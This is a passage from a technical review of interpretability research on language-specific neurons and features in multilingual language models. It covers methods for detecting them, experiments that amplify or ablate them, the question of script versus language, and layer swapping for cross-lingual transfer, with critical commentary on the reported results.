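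Llama 2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of its Indonesian neurons to their average level on Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent.

### Neurons as language detectors

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how well each neuron's output identifies a language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged a neuron's output over each text, and ranked all 3,000 texts by that average. The neuron's *average precision* for French is 1 if the 500 French texts come first and lowest if they come last. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose output drops on French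 text also identifies French.

Their definition of a neuron is broader than that of Tang and colleagues. They count 1.36 million neurons in Llama 2 7B, while Tang and colleagues count 352,000. The larger count matches the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in the model's layers, including those in attention.

Kojima and colleagues report that the sets for different languages overlap by less than 5 percent. That is true of most pairs, but in the smallest BLOOM model, French and Spanish shared 168 of 2,000 neurons, or 8.4 percent. The method also makes a low overlap likely. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish texts doesn't separate them, so it scores poorly as a detector of either language and probably ends up in neither set. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence that few neurons serve both languages.

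They fixed the output of each neuron they found at its median value for the target language, rather than removing the neurons. They then had the model write 100 texts from an empty prompt and counted how many were in that language. Averaged over six languages, the share rose from 9 to 88 percent in a small XGLM model, from 12 to 93 percent in a small BLOOM model and from 15 to 36 percent in Llama 2 7B. Fixing only the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision gave 80, 55 and 15 percent, so the neurons with the lowest average precision also contribute.

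The neurons affect which language a model writes in more than how well it uses that language. When the prompt asked for a translation into an unspecified "target language", fixing the activations of the German neurons made Llama 2 7B write German in 66 of 100 cases instead of none, and many of the translations were usable. XGLM and BLOOM also switched language more often, but their output was usually not a translation. When the prompt named German as the target, fixing the neurons of another language changed almost nothing.

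### Finding neurons by the effect of removing them

Activity is an indirect sign of importance, since a neuron can respond strongly and still add little to the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues therefore score a neuron by how much its layer's output changes when the neuron is removed. They assign the neuron to a language if this change exceeds a fixed threshold for every text in a sample of that language.

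Removing neurons one at a time would take millions of runs. For feed-forward neurons, a shortcut makes this unnecessary. Removing neuron k takes away only its own contribution to the layer's output, its response aₖ times its row wₖ of W_down, so for a single token

‖FFN(x) − FFN without k(x)‖ = |aₖ| · ‖wₖ‖

One ordinary run of the model gives all the aₖ, so researchers can score every neuron in a layer at once. Under this formula, the removal score for these neurons is the size of the response multiplied by the length of the output vector. The score measures the effect on one layer, which later layers may amplify or cancel. For attention weights, the shortcut requires recomputing the softmax that sets how much each token draws on the others.

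Zhao and colleagues tested the method on article summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Switching off about 0.13 percent of the neurons in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, lowered its average score from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. The selected neurons are clearly important, but the method doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that is essential to all text qualifies as both a French neuron and a Chinese one, and switching it off ruins summaries in both languages.

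### Shared and exclusive neurons

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, used this kind of detection to compare English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sentences in each language. A neuron is *shared* if it is important in all six languages, and *exclusive* to a language if it is important in that language but not in all six. Each group contained roughly 0.3 percent of a model's neurons, again counting any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron.

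Chen and colleagues then divided the number of shared neurons by the average number of exclusive neurons per language. This ratio rose from one generation of a model to the next, along with scores on MGSM and on MMMLU, a set of translated multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Among models of the same family and similar size, the correlation between the ratio and these scores averaged 0.92. Chen and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they develop a small core of language-agnostic parameters.

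The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. One group has only three models (Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), and with three points a correlation of 0.92 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Several such groups together are more convincing, but anything that grew steadily over these generations, such as the amount of training text, would also correlate with the scores.

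The definition of "exclusive" is a more serious problem. The paper's introduction describes exclusive neurons as active for only one language, but its formula removes only the neurons shared by all six. A neuron that is important in every language except Swahili therefore counts as exclusive five times, once for each of the other languages. To see how this affects the ratio, suppose a model has 300 neurons that are important in all six languages, 200 that are important in all but Swahili, and 100 per language that are important only in that language. Further training then improves its Swahili, and the 200 neurons become important in Swahili too.

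| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important in all six languages | 300 | 500 |
| Important in all but Swahili | 200 | 0 |
| Important in one language only, per language | 100 | 100 |
| Average number of "exclusive" neurons | 267 | 100 |
| Shared ratio | 1.1 | 5.0 |

The ratio more than quadruples although the number of neurons important in only one language hasn't changed. A rising ratio could mean only that the weakest of the six languages has caught up. Sharing would still have increased, but this would not show that the number of language-specific neurons falls. Reporting how many neurons are important in exactly one language, exactly two, and so on up to six would show whether it does.

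Chen and colleagues also compared how much the two groups matter. For each language they switched off each group in turn and divided the damage per shared neuron by the damage per exclusive neuron:

Imp = (ΔPPL_shared / N_shared) / (ΔPPL_exclusive / N_exclusive)

Here ΔPPL is the rise in perplexity and N is the number of neurons in the group. The *language-agnostic score* is log(1 + the average of Imp over the six languages), which equals log 2 when both kinds of neuron are equally important. Older models such as LLaMA 1 and Qwen1.5 scored close to log 2. In Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than switching off the exclusive ones.

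Part of that gap comes from using perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Suppose removing a model's exclusive neurons raises its loss from 2 to 4, and removing an equal number of shared neurons raises it from 2 to 8. The second increase is 3 times the first. The corresponding perplexities are about 7, 55 and 2,981, so measured in perplexity the second increase is about 63 times the first. The shared neurons in newer models do seem to be much more important, but the size of the perplexity gap is weak evidence of how much. We also can't tell from perplexity what these neurons do. They may do abstract reasoning, but perplexity would rise just as sharply if they kept hidden states at a workable scale or handled punctuation.

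Lastly, Chen and colleagues trained only one group of neurons at a time on 100,000 general documents per language and retested the models. The table shows the average gain on MGSM over five languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Exclusive neurons trained | Random neurons trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 | −0.6 |

Training the shared neurons instead added 3.1 points in the 1B model and 5.7 in the 3B model. Chen and colleagues recommend training the exclusive neurons in models with a high language-agnostic score, such as the 8B model, because the shared ones have little room to improve. On MMMLU, training the exclusive neurons of the 8B model added 1.7 points, while training the shared ones added 0.1.

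Judging by the random control, the selected neurons are probably better to train than arbitrary ones. But the recommendation rests on three models that also differ in size, and individual results are noisy. In the 3B model, for instance, training random neurons raised the German score by 6.0 points, compared with 8.4 for the exclusive neurons. The gains also don't show that the trained weights were specific to one language, since "exclusive" includes neurons used in up to five languages.

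### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE records only whether an activation is positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in September 2026, uses all the values a neuron takes. For each neuron and language it builds a histogram of activations over 100,000 tokens, p(v), and measures how much the histograms of two languages, a and b, have in common:

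S(a, b) = ∫ min(pₐ(v), p_b(v)) dv

This *overlap coefficient* is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then tries every way of dividing the languages into two groups and keeps the division with the least overlap. If the most similar pair of languages from opposite groups has an overlap below a set limit, the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group. In Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 0.40, set by selecting the most clearly divided 1 percent of neurons. A neuron whose smaller group contains one language is a *single-language neuron*, and any other selected neuron is a *multi-language neuron*.

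LAPE detects a single-language neuron only if its activations are positive for that language and negative for the others. It misses neurons with the reverse pattern, as well as neurons whose activations have the same sign for every language but are much larger or smaller for one. For example, a neuron that is active on 5 percent of tokens in one language and 90 percent in three others distinguishes the first language almost perfectly. Yet its entropy is 1.17 nats, much closer to the maximum of 1.39 than to the 0.71 of the clearly specific neuron above.

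Most of the English neurons that the new method finds behave like this. In the three models examined, 63 to 72 percent of them have a negative average activation on English text, which may explain why LAPE finds so few neurons for English. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activation of the English neurons is 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages. Calling many of them neurons for non-English text would be at least as accurate.

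Whether these neurons matter depends on how researchers change their activations. The paper's main experiments replace each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, rather than setting it to zero. The table compares both interventions in Llama 3.1 8B by the increase in loss per token on Wikipedia text in the language whose neurons were changed.

| Language | Set to zero: LAPE | Set to zero: new method | Replaced by average: LAPE | Replaced by average: new method |
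| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| Average of seven languages | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |

With replacement, the new method's 2,972 neurons do about twice as much damage as LAPE's 4,587. The paper reports 4.9 times as much damage per neuron, averaged over languages. When both sets are set to zero, which is the usual test, LAPE's neurons do slightly more damage in total. The English results explain much of the difference. Setting the English neurons to zero changes almost nothing, because they are already near zero on English text. Replacing their activations with the average for other languages falsely signals to the model that the text is not English. The model uses that signal, but it can process English without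 these neurons being active.

An experiment with generated text supports this reading. The researchers tried to make the model switch from English to another language by changing its English neurons along with those of the target language. Changing only the English neurons with negative averages worked 75 percent of the time. Changing only those with positive averages worked 15 percent of the time, and changing LAPE's neurons worked 1 percent of the time.

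As a control, shifting random neurons in the same layers by equally many standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013, which rules out the possibility that any large change to the activations would do the same damage. Replacing one language's activations lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MGSM score by an average of 9.4 percentage points in that language but only 0.2 points in the others, so the weights that do arithmetic seem to have stayed usable. This is some of the better evidence that languages function independently in the model, although MGSM covered only five of them.

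Chinese is the exception, with only 27 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B specific to it and 376 that it shares with other languages. It shares 232 of those only with Japanese, and replacing their activations raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. Without Japanese in the comparison, these neurons would have looked specific to Chinese. Whether a neuron is labeled "single-language" therefore depends on which languages are tested. Only seven were tested here, so many neurons may also be used for others, such as Korean or Italian.

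LAPE has another limitation in recent models, where a neuron's response is the product of two factors, SiLU(x W_gate) and x W_up. LAPE uses only the sign of the first. If the first factor is 0.5 and the second is −2, the neuron counts as active although its response is −1. The sign of the full response gives almost no information either, because it is positive about half the time at every layer. Choosing neurons by the full response reduced LAPE's selectivity, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the others, from 22.8 to 4.5. It reduced the distribution-aware method's selectivity from 273.7 to 193.9.

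The two methods mostly identify different neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 989 neurons are in both sets, a third of the new method's single-language neurons and about a fifth of LAPE's. Those 989 had by far the highest selectivity, so agreement between the methods is a useful sign that a neuron favours one language.

### Where the neurons are

Early studies found language-specific neurons concentrated at both ends of the network, as the three-stage picture predicts. In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second of 80 layers, around 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues also found concentrations in the first and last few layers. Published counts for other models are less symmetrical.

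| Model | Method | Share in first six layers | Share in last six layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | LAPE | 27% | 29% |
| BLOOM 7B (30 layers) | LAPE | under 1% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | LAPE | 4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Distribution-aware | 5% | 73% |
| SmolLM3 3B (36 layers) | Distribution-aware | 13% | 66% |

Every row shows a concentration near the output, but only Llama 2 has a large one near the input. LAPE gives very different results for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so the difference is at least partly due to the models. The method also affects the results. In smaller BLOOM models, Kojima and colleagues found neurons for English, French, Spanish and Chinese near both the input and the output, although their count includes attention and neurons whose output drops for the target language.

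Removal-based detection gives different results again. In Mistral 7B, Zhao and colleagues found fewer language-specific neurons in the middle layers' attention blocks, but roughly the same number in the feed-forward blocks at every depth. They take this to mean that the middle layers still retrieve knowledge in many languages. A simpler explanation is that their definition also includes neurons that matter in every language, which would hide any drop in the number that matter in only one.

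## Do the neurons and features labelled as language-specific really serve one language?

Few of the neurons and features labelled as language-specific serve only one language. Changing the labelled neurons often changes the language a model writes in, so the labels have some basis. But closely related languages share many of these neurons, and amplifying them adds little when the prompt already names the language. Some also seem to respond more to a writing system than to a language.

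### Editing neurons to transfer a skill

If a model's Hindi neurons contained its ability in Hindi, adjusting them might help the model do a task in Hindi that it had learned in English. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage.

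They then tested the models in other languages while fixing the activations of the target language's neurons, either at zero or at values taken from Wikipedia text in that language. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with neurons selected by LAPE, the entropy measure of Tang and colleagues. XNLI scores are the percentage of correct answers, and XQuAD scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly.

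| Task and language | Unchanged | Fixed at mean | Fixed at 90th percentile | Set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

The best gains were 0.4 points on XNLI and 2 points on XQuAD. The most informative result is for Chinese, where exact answers fell from 56 to 10 percent when these neurons were held at their average for Chinese text. This should have done no harm if the neurons only signalled that the text is Chinese, so the drop suggests that their variation from token to token carries information the model needs. Many of the wrong answers were probably near misses, since a score that gives partial credit fell only from 77.5 to 62.8.

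Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity without a comparable loss on the tasks. This holds for XNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels, but not for XQuAD with LAPE neurons, where zeroing lowered all six scores across the two models by 9 to 33 points.

They also tried choosing neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high threshold. This selected a largely different set, and zeroing that set lowered scores by at most 5 points on either task. The method is applied to each language separately, so it doesn't ensure that the selected neurons are specific to one.

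Training the neurons didn't help either. Mondal and colleagues trained Llama's English neurons, the target language's neurons or both on the English XNLI examples, and every score stayed within 0.4 points of the original. Training random neurons gave similar results. The test was weak, though, because they also trained the attention layers in every version, which was probably enough to learn the task. Hindi neurons are also mostly inactive on English text, so training on English examples can change them only a little.

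These results are evidence against using the neurons as a shortcut for transferring a skill from English to Hindi. The neurons may still matter for Hindi itself, as the XQuAD losses suggest. The results also don't rule out training on text in the target language, which is how Chen and colleagues gained about four points on MGSM.

### Amplifying the neurons

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, raised the activations of LAPE neurons for 18 languages. They used six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families, the last of which focuses on Southeast Asian languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence in its language, then fixed the neuron at the highest of these averages.

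To measure the effect on output language, they gave the three smaller models incomplete facts, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compared the probabilities of the right answer in two languages:

δ = log p(answer in target language) − log p(answer in original language)

The score is the share of cases in which δ rises after the change, and it averaged 92 percent. Any rise counts, however small, so this average does not show near-complete control. If the probability of the target-language answer goes from 0.001 to 0.002 while the original answer stays at 0.5, the case counts as a success even though the model would still write the original answer. From Indonesian to Malay, which are very similar and share many neurons, the score was only 48 percent in Qwen2.5 and 57 percent in Gemma 2, close to chance.

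A translation test gives a better idea of what the neurons do. The model translated from English with a prompt that either named the target language or only called it "the target language". The table shows BLEU scores for the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model. BLEU measures how closely the short word sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target language | Named, normal | Named, amplified | Not named, normal | Not named, amplified |
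| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Italian | 17.4 | 16.9 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Portuguese | 31.0 | 31.2 | 0.6 | 19.1 |

Amplifying the neurons has roughly the same effect as naming the language in the prompt. When the prompt already names it, amplification changes little, so it doesn't seem to make the model better at translating. The German neurons that Kojima and colleagues identified likewise mattered mainly when the prompt didn't specify the language.

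Tests of reasoning gave similar results. Amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points across the six models and three tests. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 1.4 to 7.2 points on the two tests of commonsense reasoning, but by at most about 1 point on a test of regional knowledge. This difference is unsurprising, because Thai neurons are already active on Thai text, whereas activating them during an Italian question gives the model conflicting signals about the language.

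### Language arithmetic

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, tested whether such changes are enough to make a model answer in another language. For each neuron of the target language, they added its average activation b in that language to its current activation a:

a ← a + b

Adding to a neuron's value preserves its variation from token to token, which would be lost if the value were fixed. They also switched off the neurons for the prompt's language. The prompts were six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and an automatic classifier identified the language of each answer. The table gives the percentage of answers in the desired language for Llama 3.1 8B.

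| Change | Top 1% of neurons | Top 5% of neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add target neurons | 30.5 | 43.3 |
| Add target neurons, switch off source neurons | 42.3 | 55.4 |
| Replace target activations, switch off source neurons | 35.7 | 42.8 |

Even the best combination failed in almost half of cases. This result differs from the 92 percent above at least partly because Gurgurov and colleagues counted what the model wrote, while Rahmanisa and colleagues counted shifts in probability. Languages with plenty of training text, such as Chinese, Japanese and German, were easier to impose than those with little.

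Gurgurov and colleagues also report gains of up to 10 to 20 percent on translation, question answering and other tasks, and contrast them with the negative result of Mondal and colleagues. The two experiments are hard to compare because Mondal and colleagues had already trained their models on the tasks, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues only prompted models that had no such training. A model without that training can lose points by answering in the wrong language, which activating these neurons can correct. Performance in Hindi and Urdu also improved when Gurgurov and colleagues activated the neurons of nearly any other language, so those gains did not come from anything specific to Hindi or Urdu.

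Here too, the labels depend on which languages the researchers compare. In Llama 3.1, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, more than two-thirds of each language's set. In a comparison without Danish or the other Germanic languages, most of these would have looked specific to Swedish.

The neurons labelled English also don't account for all of Llama 3.1's tendency to write English. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched them off and asked the model a set of English questions, it answered some in Spanish, French or Russian but still answered others in English.

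### Features from sparse autoencoders

If individual neurons are too mixed to isolate a language, some other unit might do better. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a much larger set of features, of which only a few can be active at once. It resembles the second network that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace Claude's computations, except that it reproduces its own input. It works in two steps:

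z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the output of a feed-forward block, x̂ is the reconstruction, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. For Llama 3.2 1B, x has 2,048 entries and z has about 131,000, but the autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

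In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE to these features and added stricter conditions. A feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of texts in at least one of 15 languages. Its activation probability in the language where it was highest also had to be more than twice that in any other language. Of about two million features in the model, 540 met these conditions, mostly in the middle and late layers.

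The researchers then compared these features with LAPE neurons in the same model. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language. Suppressing its neurons had a smaller effect that spread more to other languages. The researchers also used both to detect a text's language, by counting how many of each language's features or neurons were active on it. The features did almost as well as fastText, a widely used classifier, while the neurons did poorly.

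The features isolated a language better than neurons did in Llama 3.2 1B, but this advantage may not hold in other models. In Gemma 2, the two were about equally good at identifying languages. Part of the difference in Llama may also come from how the neurons and features were selected. LAPE can select a neuron that is equally active for two languages, while the half-of-the-maximum condition used for features rules this out. Applying the same condition to neurons would make the comparison fairer.

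Some of the selected features also respond to other languages. One feature labelled Turkish is active on verb endings in Romance languages, and one labelled Japanese responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. LAPE measures how often a unit is active, not how strongly, so it can select a feature that is active much more often in one language but responds most strongly in another.

### Script or language?

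Chinese, Hindi and Russian differ from English in script as well as in words and grammar, so a neuron that responds only to Hindi text might be responding to Devanagari, Hindi's usual script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tried to separate the effects of script and language by converting text in about ten languages into Latin letters. They used four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

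The researchers applied LAPE separately to the original and the romanised text, then measured the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of neurons, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity averaged about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. The neurons for romanised text had almost nothing in common with those for English, so the change of alphabet didn't simply make the model treat Hindi as English. When the researchers instead shuffled the words of each sentence, the similarity was around 0.6. The selection therefore depends much more on the written form of the words than on their order.

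The low similarity does not prove that the neurons stop responding when the script changes, because the researchers selected neurons separately for each version and romanised the other languages too. Suppose a neuron is active on 80 percent of Hindi tokens in either script, and on 5, 10 and 5 percent of tokens in Urdu, Marathi and Bengali in their original scripts. Romanising these languages makes them look more like Hindi, and the neuron is now active on 40 percent of tokens in each. Its entropy rises from 0.71 to 1.33 nats, close to the maximum, so LAPE would probably drop it even though its response to Hindi hasn't changed. Taking the neurons selected on Devanagari text and measuring their activity on romanised Hindi would avoid this problem.

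Romanised text may also be hard for the models to understand. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues had the models translate it into English and scored the translations by how close they were in meaning to a reference translation.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, original script | Llama 3 8B, romanised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |
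| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The model clearly understands romanised Russian, so incomprehension can't explain a low overlap there. It could well explain one for Japanese and Korean.

Serbian is a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B and compared which sparse autoencoder features were active at the end of each sentence. The table shows the Jaccard similarity averaged over all layers.

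| Pair of sentences | What differs | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

Karne found that changing only the script altered the active features less than changing the language did. This does not necessarily contradict Verma and colleagues, who looked only at the small minority of units that distinguish languages. Karne counted all active features, many of which concern the meaning of the sentence and should stay active when the alphabet changes. Both results can hold if the units labelled as language-specific depend on the script but most of the model's processing does not.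 Applying LAPE to Serbian in both scripts would test this directly.

Interventions suggest that some of the labelled neurons control script. When Verma and colleagues switched off the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected on both normal and shuffled text, perplexity in Llama 3 8B rose by a factor of 4.3, compared with 1.02 for random neurons. In the smaller Llama, the same intervention produced words that mixed scripts. One continuation contained the Hindi word for "tenants" with its beginning and end in Devanagari and "edar" in Latin letters in the middle, so the intervention had evidently disrupted the script but not the choice of word.

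The paper's summary says that the neurons important for generation are those that stay the same when the surface form changes. That fits the shuffling experiment but not the romanisation experiment in Llama 3 8B. In the latter, replacing the activations of Hindi neurons with their averages on English text raised perplexity by a factor of 7.7 for neurons selected only in Devanagari and 1.06 for those selected in both scripts. The results for Gemma 2 2B are inconclusive because switching off random neurons in that model changed perplexity by factors between 0.15 and 3.2.

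But script can't be the whole explanation, because French, Indonesian and Vietnamese all use Latin letters and LAPE finds separate neurons for each. Vocabulary and common letter sequences also distinguish languages, and shuffling the words leaves both intact. A neuron that responds to frequent French word endings is specific to French in a useful sense, although it may have nothing to do with French grammar.

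Labels for shared features are no more reliable. Karne also examined features that responded to the same content in English and Russian and had been automatically labelled with a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". Late in the network, these features failed to respond to 7 percent of English paraphrases, 26 percent of the same sentences in Serbian Latin script and 35 percent in Serbian Cyrillic. The English figure is low partly because a feature had to respond to the original English sentence to be included. That can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Karne suggests the gap exists because Serbian Cyrillic was rare in the training data.

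### Is a neuron a sound unit?

Mondal and colleagues attribute their negative result to *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in several combinations. On this view, switching off a "Hindi neuron" also slightly impairs whatever else that neuron does. Sparse autoencoders are a way to separate the concepts.

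The English training text and the already trained attention layers could also explain the failed transfer, so it doesn't show that mixing is the cause. Even a neuron with a single function might serve several languages. It could mark plurals in every Romance language, or continue a word in Devanagari whether the text is Hindi or Marathi. Either neuron would be easy to understand, but a label naming a single language would be wrong.

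These experiments are also harder to interpret if a neuron has one effect when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, because setting the activation to zero removes both. LAPE looks at only one sign of one factor in the neuron's response, so it could label a neuron by one effect while the ablation also disrupts the other. Researchers could check this by changing only the activations with the sign used to label the neuron.

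A single neuron, even one with a clear function, usually can't account for a model's use of a language. In experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues, changing five times as many neurons raised the success rate from 42 to 55 percent, so neurons beyond the most selective 1 percent also influence the choice of language. The evidence for language-specific processing is therefore stronger for groups of neurons than for individual ones, and many of those groups serve a language family or a script.

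## Can language skill and task skill be trained in different weights?

Language skill and task skill can be trained in different weights to some extent. Fine-tuning (training further on a smaller set of examples) only the middle layers of a dense model on English mathematics gives most of the benefit of fine-tuning every layer. Researchers can also combine the outer layers of a copy trained on Swahili with the middle layers of a copy trained on mathematics, and the result is often better at Swahili mathematics than either copy. But most of these gains are small, and several ways of dividing the weights work about equally well. In some experiments, training only the layers that supposedly handle language also raised scores on other tasks.

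### Language subnetworks

Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, asked how far a model becomes divided by language when its training doesn't require it. They used XLM-R, an older multilingual model suited to classifying text, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples in five languages for each of three tasks. The tasks were natural language inference (XNLI), recognising paraphrases, and telling positive product reviews from negative ones.

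A *subnetwork* is what remains of a model after pruning. Choenni and colleagues pruned attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. The version of XLM-R they used has 144 heads. They found the subnetwork for a language, such as Korean, as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task in Korean.
2. Give each head a switch ξ, set to 1, and estimate the head's importance as the average of |∂L/∂ξ| over Korean texts. This is how strongly the loss L responds to a small turn of the switch.
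3. Remove the 10 percent of heads with the lowest importance.
4. Repeat until performance falls to 95 percent of its original level.

This removed between 42 and 84 heads, so the subnetworks were large and had to overlap. On paraphrases, the German subnetwork had 102 heads and the English one had 88. They shared about 77, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 62. On XNLI, the English subnetwork contained every head in the German one.

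Two languages could still use the same heads differently, so Choenni and colleagues also traced predictions back to training examples. They used a method called TracIn, which estimates the influence of a training example z on a test example z′ as

I(z, z′) = Σₑ cos(∇L(z, θₑ), ∇L(z′, θₑ))

where θₑ is the model's weights after pass e through the training data, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in weight space that changes the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on z also improves the prediction for z′. For each test example, the researchers took the 100 most helpful training examples and counted how many came from each language. If language made no difference, each of the five would supply about 20.

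When the researchers applied a language's own subnetwork, the share of examples from that language mostly rose by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random subnetworks, which they tried for German paraphrases, did not produce this rise. So some specialisation arises without being imposed, but it is slight. For German reviews, the "German" subnetwork increased the influence of English more than that of German, with the English share rising from 17 to 24 percent and the German share from 33 to 35 percent.

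The researchers then tried to make the subnetworks specialise by letting each language's examples update only its own subnetwork. Average accuracy on paraphrases rose from 74.8 to 78.4 percent, perhaps partly because the model was no longer tested without heads it had relied on in training, but several subnetworks came to depend less on their own language. Random subnetworks trained in the same way became extremely specialised. For the English one, 97 percent of the most helpful examples were in English. But the random subnetworks averaged only about 56 percent accuracy on a task with two possible answers. So training can make almost any set of heads specialise in a language, but the more specialised subnetworks in these experiments were less accurate.

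### Layer swapping

Developers have plenty of English mathematics exercises for training models but almost none in languages such as Swahili or Telugu. To address this, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They trained some copies on English word problems and others on general instructions in the target language, without any mathematics. They call these copies "experts", but each is a whole model, unrelated to the experts in an MoE layer.

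In the language copies, the attention weights in the first and last few layers changed most. In the mathematics copies, the first 16 layers hardly changed, while both attention and feed-forward weights changed in the second half of the model.

The size of a change was a poor guide to its importance, because the mathematics copies needed 70 to 80 percent of their weight changes to keep their gains. Location was a better guide. The researchers could reset the first five and last two layers to their original values without losing the improvement in mathematics, which left those layers free for the language copy. The merging procedure, which needs no further training, is as follows:

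1. Take the first three to five layers, and up to two of the last, from the language copy.
2. Take the middle layers from the mathematics copy.
3. Optionally, average the two copies for one or two layers at each boundary.
4. Average the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

The table gives average MGSM scores in percent. The bottom row is the mean of the four languages.

| Language | Original | Language copy | Mathematics copy | All weights averaged | Layer swap, default | Layer swap, best setting |
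| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Mean | 24.9 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 33.7 |

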